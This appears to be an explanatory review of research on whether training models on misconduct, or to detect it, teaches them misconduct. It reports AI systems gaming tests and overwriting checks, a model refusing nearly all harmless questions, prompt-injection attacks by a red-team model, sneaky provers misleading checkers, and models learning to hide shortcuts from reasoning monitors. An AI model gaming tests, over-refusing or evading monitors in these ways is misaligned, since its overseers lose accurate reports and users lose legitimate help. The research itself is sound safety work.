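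Both collections used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so reading about cheating did not by itself make the models cheat. Their behavior depended on what the documents said about Claude, though not in every case. One model didn't cheat more after reading that Claude cheats, and the smallest model didn't cheat less after reading that Claude doesn't.

Reading either collection of documents about reward seeking did affect how the models reasoned. The largest model reasoned about how to maximise its reward in 0.5% of cases before reading either collection, 7.3% after reading the documents saying that Claude cheats, and 2.2% after reading those saying that it doesn't. Hu and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to documents that described following the user's wishes as the best way to get a high reward.

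The more serious behaviour was rare and mostly went away. After simple training in how to format its answers, the Haiku model trained on documents saying that Claude cheats tried to overwrite the tests for its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the original model. Training closer to what Anthropic uses for its products reduced this to zero or nearly zero. It also removed the increase in deception, apart from a small rise in deceptive reasoning under one training method. Some milder effects lasted, including a greater tendency under some methods to agree with users' politics. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and note that they used a very large volume of text, 150 million tokens for those documents about Claude cheating.

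#### Changing what a model reads from the start

Hu and colleagues trained models on extra documents after pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then asked the models to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, such as one where a model could secretly make its successor loyal to itself. They wrote the extra documents to match one set of questions and kept a second set to check whether the effect carried over to it.

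| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect that didn't carry over to the other questions. Since each question had two options, a model choosing at random would score 50%, so even 51% doesn't show a leaning towards misbehaviour. Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, although they made up only about 1% of the training text. They also worked better than filtering, which removed 9% of the original text. (Developers who filter dangerous knowledge from pretraining have a different aim, which is to limit what a model is able to do.)

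All four models then went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary web text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to train away once a model has learned a clear concept of it. That would help anyone who needs to teach a model about misconduct, but the evidence comes from a single model.

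Choosing between two answers is also very different from acting. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that all four of these models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on bad examples, even the one that was best behaved at the start. So good pretraining text did not protect a model against later training on harmful answers.

#### Opinions that do not reach behaviour

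Learning to cheat on programming tests, a form of reward hacking, can make a model misaligned more broadly, just as learning to write insecure code can. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether training the model beforehand on documents could prevent it instead. The documents said that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests.

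They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 such documents. As intended, its stated opinions shifted to favor reward hacking, even when challenged, and to approve of its own cheating. Then they used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that cheating earned more reward than honest work. By the end, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

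Reading the documents didn't protect the models. Cheating models that had read them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on an average of ten misalignment measures, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't. But when the same idea was in the instructions during training, models scored about the same as those that never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny mention that another group found no measurable benefit from such instructions in its own models.

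Their explanation is that training on documents can create a new association more easily than it can undo an old one. When they trained a model on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, a link the model didn't already have, it began to reason that way after learning to cheat. Its pretraining data had presumably linked cheating to bad character many times. The explanation is tentative because they tested only one model and one set of programming problems.

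The documents also made the model learn to cheat faster. In nearly every run, it was cheating within 10 to 15 training steps. Jose and Stastny attribute this to both the documents' descriptions of the tricks and their approving tone. This is perhaps the clearest case of reading about wrongdoing leading to more of it, but the model also needed a reward for cheating.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, come closer to separating the effects of knowledge and reward. They gave four open models documents about how a testing system works, then rewarded them for passing its tests, and all four learned to cheat. They also tested whether other AI agents would copy the cheating after seeing these models' code. Agents often did when the model had both read the documents and received the rewards, but almost none did when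 it had only read the documents or only received the rewards.

These results are fairly reassuring for a bank's fraud detector. Its training data describe what human thieves do, which is little evidence that an AI assistant would steal, and nobody rewards the detector for stealing. Detectors that watch other AI systems for misconduct call for more care, because their training data consist of AI systems misbehaving. If the loss is computed only on the verdicts, the model learns to report that behaviour. But if a developer adds the same records to a model's pretraining data so that it will recognise misconduct later, the model learns to predict what the misbehaving AI does next.

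## How do models trained as safety classifiers behave when asked for harmful content?

None of those studies asked a finished safety classifier for harmful content. OpenAI did in October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of classifiers that read a written policy and use reasoning to judge whether a text breaks it. OpenAI made them by fine-tuning its open chat models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) advises against using the classifiers as chatbots. Because anyone can download the weights and use them that way, OpenAI also tested them as chatbots. It ran the same tests on the original chat models to compare behavior before and after classifier training.

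### The classifiers and the chat models they came from

The training improved detection. In OpenAI's internal test, a model receives a text and several policies, and gets credit only if it judges the text correctly under all of them. The larger model's score rose from 32.5% to 46.3% and the smaller one's from 32.1% to 43.6%. On two public benchmarks, the gains were between 2.5 and 4.2 points.

OpenAI then gave all four models conversations in which a user asks for something OpenAI's rules forbid, and had other language models mark whether each answer broke those rules. The table shows results from a newer set of longer conversations, which are more like real use. An older set of requests had become too easy to be informative, with nearly every score above 95%. The averages weight all 11 categories equally, including five not shown.

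| Percentage | gpt-oss-120b | Classifier (120b) | gpt-oss-20b | Classifier (20b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts judged correctly under every policy | 32.5 | 46.3 | 32.1 | 43.6 |
| Safe answers: non-violent crime | 69.2 | 67.4 | 65.6 | 58.5 |
| Safe answers: violent crime | 81.7 | 79.2 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| Safe answers: intent to self-harm | 95.0 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 83.5 |
| Safe answers: threatening hate | 89.8 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 79.7 |
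| Safe answers: personal data | 88.8 | 92.5 | 92.1 | 90.6 |
| Safe answers: sexual content involving minors | 96.7 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Safe answers: average of 11 categories | 88.2 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |

The classifiers' average scores were 3.2 points below the chat models' at one size and 2.2 points below at the other. This fits OpenAI's conclusion that the classifiers generally perform on par with the chat models, with minor declines in some categories and improvements in others. But at both sizes, nine of the 11 categories got worse and two got better. If each category were equally likely to rise or fall, nine or more would fall about 3% of the time, so the classifiers are probably a little less safe as chatbots.

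Some of the declines also look larger when stated as the share of answers that were unsafe. In conversations about intent to self-harm, the larger model's share rose from 5.0% to 13.6%. But in conversations about minors, the smaller model's share fell from 13.4% to 3.3%. OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations each category contains, so it is hard to tell which of these changes are real.

Tests with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, were inconclusive. The larger classifier did as well as its chat model or slightly better in all four categories, but the smaller one did worse than its own in all four, by 0.7 to 4.4 points.

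### Willingness and skill

These scores measure propensity, because the models could decline and the graders checked whether they did something forbidden. A model that could write an excellent scam gets full marks if it refuses, and one that tries to help with a crime may still fail if it gets the details wrong. The small drop in safe answers therefore doesn't show that either classifier became better at wrongdoing.

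OpenAI's evidence on skill is indirect. On a general knowledge test in 14 languages, with the models reasoning at length, the larger model's average went from 81.3% to 80.9% and the smaller one's from 75.7% to 76.8%. Because OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data when it trained the classifiers, it judged that its earlier estimates of the worst someone could do with gpt-oss also applied to them.

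This argument is reasonable for dangerous technical knowledge, since a model is unlikely to learn how to grow a pathogen from reading content policies. It is less convincing for fraud or harassment, which depend more on judgement and style. A classifier that reasons about why a message is manipulative might become better at revising manipulative messages, just as the models trained to judge mathematics became better at correcting their own work. OpenAI's tests would not have detected such an improvement.

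### What other fine-tuning does to refusals

OpenAI compared each classifier only with the model it came from. It didn't fine-tune another copy of that model on an unrelated task for the same amount of time, so the comparison can't show whether learning to detect harm caused the decline or whether any further training would have caused it too.

One set of results suggests that the cause may be further training in general. OpenAI told the models never to output a certain phrase, such as "access granted", and then had users try to trick them into it. When the instruction came from the developer, the larger model withheld the phrase 90.9% of the time before classifier training and 78.9% after, and the smaller one fell from 66.1% to 43.9%. These drops are larger than any in the tests of harmful content, even though the phrase is harmless and OpenAI had trained the classifiers on examples of conflicting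 instructions. OpenAI says it doesn't know why they happened. Perhaps the models lost some of what they had learned as chat models about following rules, including the rule not to help with crimes, when they were fine-tuned.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusals even when the training data are harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often this happens in newer models. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

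The effect depended heavily on the kind of training data. Three of the datasets contain varied requests, each followed by a helpful answer. After a short training run on the best known of these, Alpaca, all seven main models complied with more harmful requests, with a median rise of 22 points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had refused to explain how to rob a bank, but it began to list the steps after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples. It still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems. Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions changed most models' compliance by only a few points, although the mathematics problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points.

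Classifier training resembles the mathematics and medical training more than it resembles Alpaca, because the model learns to do one narrow task in a set way. One would therefore expect a small decline in refusals even if the texts being classified had nothing to do with harm. Alpaca does not teach models to commit crimes, yet it weakened refusals much more than OpenAI's classifier training did. This comparison is loose because the tests differ and Cao and colleagues exclude models that reason before answering from their claims about behaviour.

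They also trained each model three times on each dataset, changing only the random seed. The three versions typically differed by 5 points in how often they complied with harmful requests, and in one case by 26. OpenAI released one classifier of each size. If OpenAI's results varied as much from run to run, another run could have produced a classifier slightly safer than the original chat model.

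### Guard models that never learned to refuse

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on about 10,500 labelled prompts and responses. Llama 2 7B had been pretrained but never trained to refuse. The researchers warn that Llama Guard may produce unethical or unsafe language if used as a chatbot, mainly because it lacks safety training for chat.

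Outside contractors tried to get harmful behaviour from Llama Guard and found no risks beyond those of the original Llama 2 7B. Inan and colleagues give no numbers for these tests, so they can't rule out a modest change. But the tests give some evidence about skill as well as willingness, because a model that doesn't refuse is more likely to show what it can do. If learning to label criminal plans had made the model much better at writing them, the contractors would have had some chance of noticing.

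Meta used the same approach for a later version. project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card, says that Meta cut down the pretrained Llama 4 Scout model and trained it to classify text and images. The card warns that hostile prompts could bypass or alter the classifier's intended use, but reports no test of the classifier as a chatbot.

Alibaba, like OpenAI, started from chat models to build the version of Qwen3Guard that writes verdicts. Published results for Qwen3Guard and Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) mostly concern the accuracy of their verdicts. ShieldGemma is a family of classifiers built on Gemma 2 that covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech.

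How readily a classifier gives harmful answers when used as a chatbot probably depends much more on the model it was built from than on its training as a classifier. Llama Guard, for example, was built from Llama 2, so a harmful answer from it is mostly evidence about Llama 2.

Classifier training may also teach a model little about harm. In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked ordinary chat models whether prompts were unsafe and compared their accuracy with that of dedicated classifiers. Across five benchmarks, the chat model Qwen3-8B averaged an F1 score of 85.0 out of 100, and the Qwen3Guard model of the same size averaged 85.6. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.9, while Llama Guard 3, which Meta fine-tuned from the pretrained version of that model, averaged 78.9. Each classifier follows its own policy, which may not match the benchmarks' labels, so its score may understate what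 it learned. Still, if a chat model can already recognise most harmful requests, training it as a classifier would teach it little new about wrongdoing.

### Recognising a harmful request and answering it anyway

Counting safe answers can't show whether chat models refuse harmful requests as reliably as they recognise them, because a model may refuse without understanding the danger or help despite understanding it. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, scores recognition and refusal separately. It calls it "informed compliance" when a model recognises the danger and helps anyway, and "blind refusal" when a model declines without any sign of knowing why.

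In an appendix, Yang and colleagues looked for informed compliance, in which a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt it has called unsafe. They asked a model whether each of a set of harmful prompts from a public moderation dataset was unsafe. They then gave the same model each prompt normally, with no extra safety instructions, and used a separate scoring prompt to judge whether its answer was harmful. They found informed compliance on about 5% of the harmful prompts, and give Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-8B as examples.

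However, the model gave its verdict and its answer in separate conversations, so the result shows that it could recognise those prompts when asked to, but not that it recognised them while answering. Similarly, a person who can spot a spelling mistake when proofreading may still make it when writing quickly.

Cao and colleagues examined the models' internal states while the models processed each request before answering. For each original chat model, they fitted a probe, a simple linear formula that separates harmful from harmless requests using the numbers inside the network. They then applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They took readings at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer begins.

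At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Cao and colleagues also measured the gap between the two groups' average scores just before the answer, relative to the spread within each group. This gap had fallen to a median of 38% of its original value in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the other models. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and those that the model went on to answer had moved furthest. It appears that the models still had the information that a request was harmful, but that it had less influence on how the answer began.

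A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The separation was also near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. On requests from new sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models. On these requests, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request, still much more than the 46% they kept just before the answer.

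A more direct experiment removed parts of the network. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that a model needs to write harmful answers. They scored each weight w as

w × ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss on a harmful answer and ∂L/∂w is how quickly that loss changes as w changes. A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the model worse at writing the answer. They set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, but spared any that were also important for ordinary tasks.

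Removing only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, was enough to make the models give far fewer harmful answers, even when an attacker had disabled their refusals and written the opening words of the answer for them. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Removing the weights needed for refusing, by contrast, left the ability to write harmful answers intact.

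This is good evidence that recognising harm and producing it depend on partly different weights, so a model could in principle improve at one without improving at the other. But Orgad and colleagues removed weights from models that were already trained, and didn't test whether training a model to recognise harm better changes its ability to produce it. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also restored most of the lost ability to produce harmful content, so removing the weights hadn't erased the underlying knowledge. The separation appeared mainly in models with safety training. In a model like Llama Guard, which was built on a model without it, the two abilities may share more weights.

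### Training a model to flag its own harmful output

If a model can recognise harm while producing it, its makers could train it to give a warning. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained three small open chat models to produce a token they never otherwise used whenever their answer was harmful or about to become so. The company running the model watches for the token and stops the answer before the user sees it.

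To get training examples, they disabled the models' refusals and collected 32 harmful answers to each harmful prompt. In each answer, they inserted the red flag at a random point, usually near the beginning. The loss has three parts:

loss = −a Σ ln p(flag) + b D(text after the flag) + c D(answers to harmless requests)

The first part trains the model to predict the flag at points in the harmful answer up to where it was inserted. D measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the original model's, and is zero when they match. The second part trains the model to continue as it would have without the flag, and the third keeps its ordinary answers unchanged. The numbers a, b and c set how much each part counts.

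Like a loss computed only on verdicts, this loss has no part that makes harmful text more likely, although the model reads a lot of such text. But this model remains a working chatbot, so it uses the same weights to write answers and to detect harmful ones.

The researchers tested the models on 159 harmful prompts. They counted a defence as successful if the model refused or if the probability of the flag token passed a threshold of 0.001 or 0.01, depending on the model. A flag could therefore count even if the model didn't output the token. The defence stopped nearly all attacks in which the user wrote the opening of the answer or asked the same question up to 16 times. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

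The flag was less reliable against attackers who could alter the model's internal activations. Removing the part of the activations associated with refusal defeated the flag in two of the three models. But someone with that much access doesn't need to defeat it, because they can read the harmful answer and ignore the flag. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge this, and intend the method for models a company runs on its own servers.

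They also tried it on a model that an attacker had made harmful by fine-tuning it on about 100 harmful examples. They had separately stored the weight changes that teach flagging, so they could add them back after the attack. The model could again flag much of its harmful output, but lowering the threshold to catch more of it also flagged more harmless answers.

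## What do adversarial training and red-team models teach the models involved?

The safety classifiers in those tests learned from fixed collections of text. Developers also train models against an opponent that keeps looking for their mistakes. The skill at attacking may be in a search program, in a second model, or in the same weights as the defence.

### Attacks from a search program

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly search for inputs that make a model fail, then train it to behave correctly on them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes this as the basic defence against jailbreaks. For the image classifiers described earlier, a short program can do the searching, and the classifier outputs only labels.

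Adversarial training can help the payment scorer catch a thief who splits one large payment into three. The three payments originally scored 0.15, 0.29 and 0.48, so they all got through. Suppose a tester's program finds this trick and the bank adds the third payment to the training data as fraud. One training step with a multiplier of 0.1 moves the four weights from −6, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5 to about −5.95, 1.55, 0.96 and 0.71. The payments now score 0.35, 0.59 and 0.79, so the bank stops the second and third. The scorer still can't split a payment, and the tester's program could already do so before the training began.

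However, the step can cause false alarms. A single payment of six times the usual amount to a new shop may well come from an honest customer buying a sofa, but its score rises from 0.33 to 0.69 and sets off the alert.

Chat models can become overcautious in the same way. One variant of adversarial training searches for damaging changes to a model's internal activations instead of its input, so the attack isn't a text that someone could send to another model. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tried a method of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B. It almost eliminated harmful answers, but on a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. The model had learned to refuse nearly everything, which doesn't require knowing how to attack.

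When developers train a chat model on written attacks, the attack is in the user's message and the reward depends on the reply, so training doesn't directly reward the model for writing attacks. The same is true of a loss computed only on verdicts. The trained model may still be more useful to someone else, since adversarially trained image classifiers, unlike ordinary ones, could be run in reverse to generate pictures.

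### A detector that trains a generator

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a detector's verdicts train a separate network to produce fakes. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced the method. The generator G turns random noise into examples, such as pictures of faces. The detector, called the discriminator, estimates the probability D(x) that an example x is real. They play the game

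min over G, max over D of E[ln D(x) for real x] + E[ln(1 − D(x)) for generated x]

where E is an average. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains how to read this from the inside out. The maximum asks for the best discriminator against the current generator, and the minimum asks for the generator that does best against that discriminator. In practice, training alternates between improving one and improving the other.

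*From GAN to WGAN* (2019) derives the best discriminator one example at a time. Let p_data be how often x occurs in the real data and p_gen how often the generator produces it. The contribution of x to the score is

p_data ln D + p_gen ln(1 − D)

This is highest where its slope is zero, which means p_data/D = p_gen/(1 − D), and therefore

D(x) = p_data/(p_data + p_gen)

If a kind of face is three times as common among the real photographs as among the generator's, the best discriminator gives it 0.75. The generator can then fool the discriminator more often by producing more faces of that kind. When every kind of face is equally common in both sets, the best discriminator gives every face 0.5 and the score reaches its minimum of −ln 4, or about −1.39.

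In a generative adversarial network, the generator never receives a real photograph. It learns about faces only by learning which changes to its output would raise its score from the discriminator, the network that detects fakes. This may be the clearest case in which training a detector also teaches production, but the network that learns to produce fakes is separate from the one that learns to detect them.

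The discriminator retains much less than the generator. Even a perfect discriminator gives only the ratio of p_data to p_gen, so recovering the real distribution also requires the generator. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator assigns every example a 0.5 probability of being real and can no longer detect the fakes it was trained on. Its training also doesn't cover examples absent from both the real data and the generator's output, so it may be poor at spotting fakes from other sources.

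### Red-team models

A red-team model attacks another model in order to find its failures. In the system that Perez and colleagues described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one language model writes questions, the target chatbot answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. In one version, the classifier's score also serves as the reward in reinforcement learning:

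reward for question x = classifier's score for the target's answer to x

Training changes only the model that writes the questions. The method found tens of thousands of failures, including replies that revealed text the chatbot had memorised from its training data.

This resembles using a toxicity predictor to guide a molecule generator, except that once the red-team model has learned which questions elicit harmful replies, it can keep generating such questions without the classifier.

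The classifier's mistakes limit how much the attacker learns. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) used a classifier to reward an attacker for making a model output false statements, and one version of the classifier led to prompts that were neither true nor false. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024), several red-team models exploited the errors of a hate-speech classifier instead of finding real failures. Using Meta's Llama Guard as the classifier reduced the problem. A better safety classifier can therefore train a better attacker, even if the classifier can't write an attack.

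*Explore, Establish, Exploit* also raises an objection to the whole approach. A developer who already has a classifier that recognises the failures could use it to block them, and red-teaming would add little. The objection is weaker when the failure is an action, such as sending a file to a stranger, because the developer would rather have a model that finishes its task safely than one that software keeps interrupting.

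#### GPT-Red

The strongest published red-team model mostly targets failures of that kind. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it uses to train a production model with reinforcement learning. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something an AI agent reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email.

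During training, GPT-Red could change one such item and test its attack on the defending model before submitting a final version. GPT-Red received a reward if the attack succeeded and stayed within the rules, and the defender received one if it resisted the attack and completed its original task. Wallace and colleagues call this self-play, but the attacker and the defenders are separate models.

In scenarios from a 2025 public contest, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human contestants when it couldn't practise on the target, and did better when it could. GPT-Red did better still. On ten other tasks that involved stealing data, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones and then stalled, while GPT-Red solved harder ones. So the general-purpose model could already attack about as well as people, and GPT-Red's extra training added skill on harder tasks. GPT-Red also achieved all three of its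 goals against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In a repeat of the contest scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one difficult class of attacks, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. These two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to GPT-Red. But in a smaller controlled experiment, defenders trained against an attacker that was also being trained ended up more robust than defenders trained against an attacker with fixed weights.

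GPT-5.6 has therefore learned from many expert attacks, so it would be good for testing whether training a model to resist attacks also teaches it to carry them out. But Wallace and colleagues report only how well it resists them.

#### What attackers and defenders fail to learn

Attacker models that succeed many times have often learned only a few kinds of attack. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders encouraged it to look for weaknesses specific to each one. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

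Defenders can also lose what they have learned. *DACE* (2026) measures this as

F = average over earlier attacks of (success rate now − success rate then)

If a set of old attacks worked 10% of the time halfway through training and works 25% of the time at the end, F is 0.15. To limit forgetting, the method keeps a pool of earlier attacks and trains the defender on them again. It also rewards the attacker for using different strategies.

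Developers can train the detector alongside the attacker and the defender. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds an evaluator that learns from the attacks and the defender's replies, using majority-vote labels. The evaluator's scores form part of the attacker's reward, so as the evaluator gets better at recognising harm, the attacker also gets a more accurate training signal for causing it.

### One model in both roles

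When the same model plays both attacker and defender, what it learns in one role can affect the other. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) advises against this, arguing that shared weights can entangle the two objectives, make the attacks less varied, or lead the attacker to refuse to attack. *MAGIC* (2026) also trains the two roles separately.

Liu and colleagues used a single model as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model receives a simple request, which may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it to make it harder to tell which. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request. A safety classifier then labels both texts. The attacker wins if it gets a harmful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one; otherwise the defender wins. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every round by refusing.

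#### How one model learns opposite goals

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use a simpler reward for a similar game. A judge gives the defender's answer a score s from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), and the rewards are

attack reward = (s − 1)/4

defence reward = (5 − s)/4

An answer that scores 4 earns the attacker 0.75 and the defender 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so if the model received their sum for everything it wrote in a round, it would get the same reward every round and learn nothing. Training therefore has to apply the attack reward to the attack and the defence reward to the answer.

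Training on a successful attack then changes the same weights to make the model more likely to write such an attack when instructed to, and less likely to comply when a user sends one. Both effects are possible because the model can learn to behave differently under different instructions. Liu and colleagues found it critical to scale each role's rewards separately before combining the updates.

They also prove that the defender is safe if the game reaches a balance where neither player can do better by changing its strategy. If some prompt still got a harmful answer, the attacker would use it every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. That contradicts the balance, so no such prompt exists. The proof doesn't show that training ever reaches this balance, or how well the attacker would do against a different model. It also counts an answer as safe if the classifier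 does.

#### Safer, with more varied attacks

Liu and colleagues trained five models this way, mixing in ordinary helpful conversations to preserve their other abilities. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to disguised harmful requests and how often it refused to write an attack when playing the attacker. The last model had been modified before the experiment to remove its refusals.

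| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Refusals as attacker, during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 53.9% | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 48.9% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 37.2% | 0.11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 21.4% | 25.27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% | 24.0% | 7.21% |

All five models became much safer as chatbots, but the Qwen models were still almost always willing to attack when instructed to. A user who sees only the chatbot could easily miss this. Liu and colleagues warn that the trained models need extra safeguards against misuse, particularly in the attacker's role.

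The Llama models' refusals suggest that learning to defend made them less willing to attack, which is the opposite of learning to commit wrongdoing by detecting it. Liu and colleagues attribute these refusals to the original Llama's strong safety training. But the version with its refusals removed had declined only 1.4% of harmful requests in one test before the game began, so its training as a defender probably caused at least some of its refusals as an attacker. Without a measurement of how often it refused to attack before training, this is only a reasonable guess.

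The evidence that the models became more skilful attackers is weaker. GPT-4o sorted samples of the attacks into 35 published tactics. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender used one tactic 86.3% of the time, while the model that played both roles used no tactic more than 29.8% of the time. The second model's attacks were clearly more varied, but this doesn't show that they succeeded more often.

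Liu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. The original model's perplexity on the new attacks was 24.74, compared with 8.62 for a baseline. They describe the baseline as the untrained model in one place and as the attacker trained alone in another. They take the increase as evidence of new strategies, but nonsense would also have high perplexity. A better test would compare how well attacks written before and after the game work on a model that took no part in the training.

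Even if the attacks did improve, that wouldn't show that learning to defend had taught the model to attack, because the game rewarded it directly for attacking. Liu and colleagues also trained a model only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks, and used it to measure how much self-play helps defence. Testing that model as an attacker would come closer to answering the question, but nobody seems to have done so.

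On the disguised requests, the largest Qwen model gave harmful answers 37.2% of the time after training as both attacker and defender, and 50.5% of the time after training only as a defender. Practice at attacking may have helped it recognise attacks. But self-play also supplied new attacks and increased the number of training examples by half, and a separate attacker could have done both.

Wang and colleagues report much larger gains in defence. Before training, six attack methods succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 38.6% to 94.5% of the time, and afterwards they succeeded 1.3% to 3.0% of the time. The training method stores failures from both roles and returns to them later, so the model also practises the attacks that are hardest for it. The two sets of results are hard to compare because the attack method PAIR initially succeeded 80.4% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests and 30.5% in Liu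 and colleagues', on what appears to be the same model.

### Provers that learn to mislead

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions to math problems, which none of the mathematics critics discussed earlier had to do. They wanted AI systems to write solutions that people could easily check, and a checker is trustworthy only if it can withstand deliberate attempts to fool it.

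Their prover is a language model that receives a school mathematics problem and an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The rewards work as follows:

- In the helpful role, the prover earns most for a correct solution that convinces the verifier.
- In the sneaky role, it earns most for an incorrect solution that convinces the verifier.

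In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from earlier provers. The prover then trains against the improved verifier.

As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, but the sneaky solutions also became more difficult to detect. GPT-4 judged more of their individual steps to be correct, which suggests that the errors were getting subtler. People with limited time to check the solutions became better at judging the helpful ones but worse at spotting the sneaky ones, even though human judgement was not part of the reward.

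A detector of mathematical errors had therefore helped train a model to mislead people. But the sneaky prover's reward counted a wrong answer as a success, much as changing a minus to a plus made the drug designers' software look for poisons. The helpful prover, trained with the same verifier, learned to write solutions that were easier to check. The verifier was a separate model that learned only to score solutions.

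The two provers share one set of weights, as in Liu and colleagues' game, so anyone who has the helpful prover may be able to get misleading solutions by giving it the sneaky instruction. The experiment used problems with known answers, so it doesn't show whether training could make lies equally subtle when the truth is harder to check.

### Detectors used as penalties

Developers can also train a model to get past a detector without meaning to. This can happen when they subtract the detector's score from the model's reward:

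reward = success at the task − penalty for what the detector flags

Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.5 on average, and the detector subtracts 0.6 whenever the model's written reasoning mentions a shortcut. Taking the shortcut openly then earns 0.4, less than honest work, but taking it without mentioning it still earns the full 1. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns more, so the model can learn to hide the shortcut without planning to.

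Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) analyses a case of this, a small training run in which a penalty reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

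If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop in vocabulary therefore probably came from briefer or vaguer mentions. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

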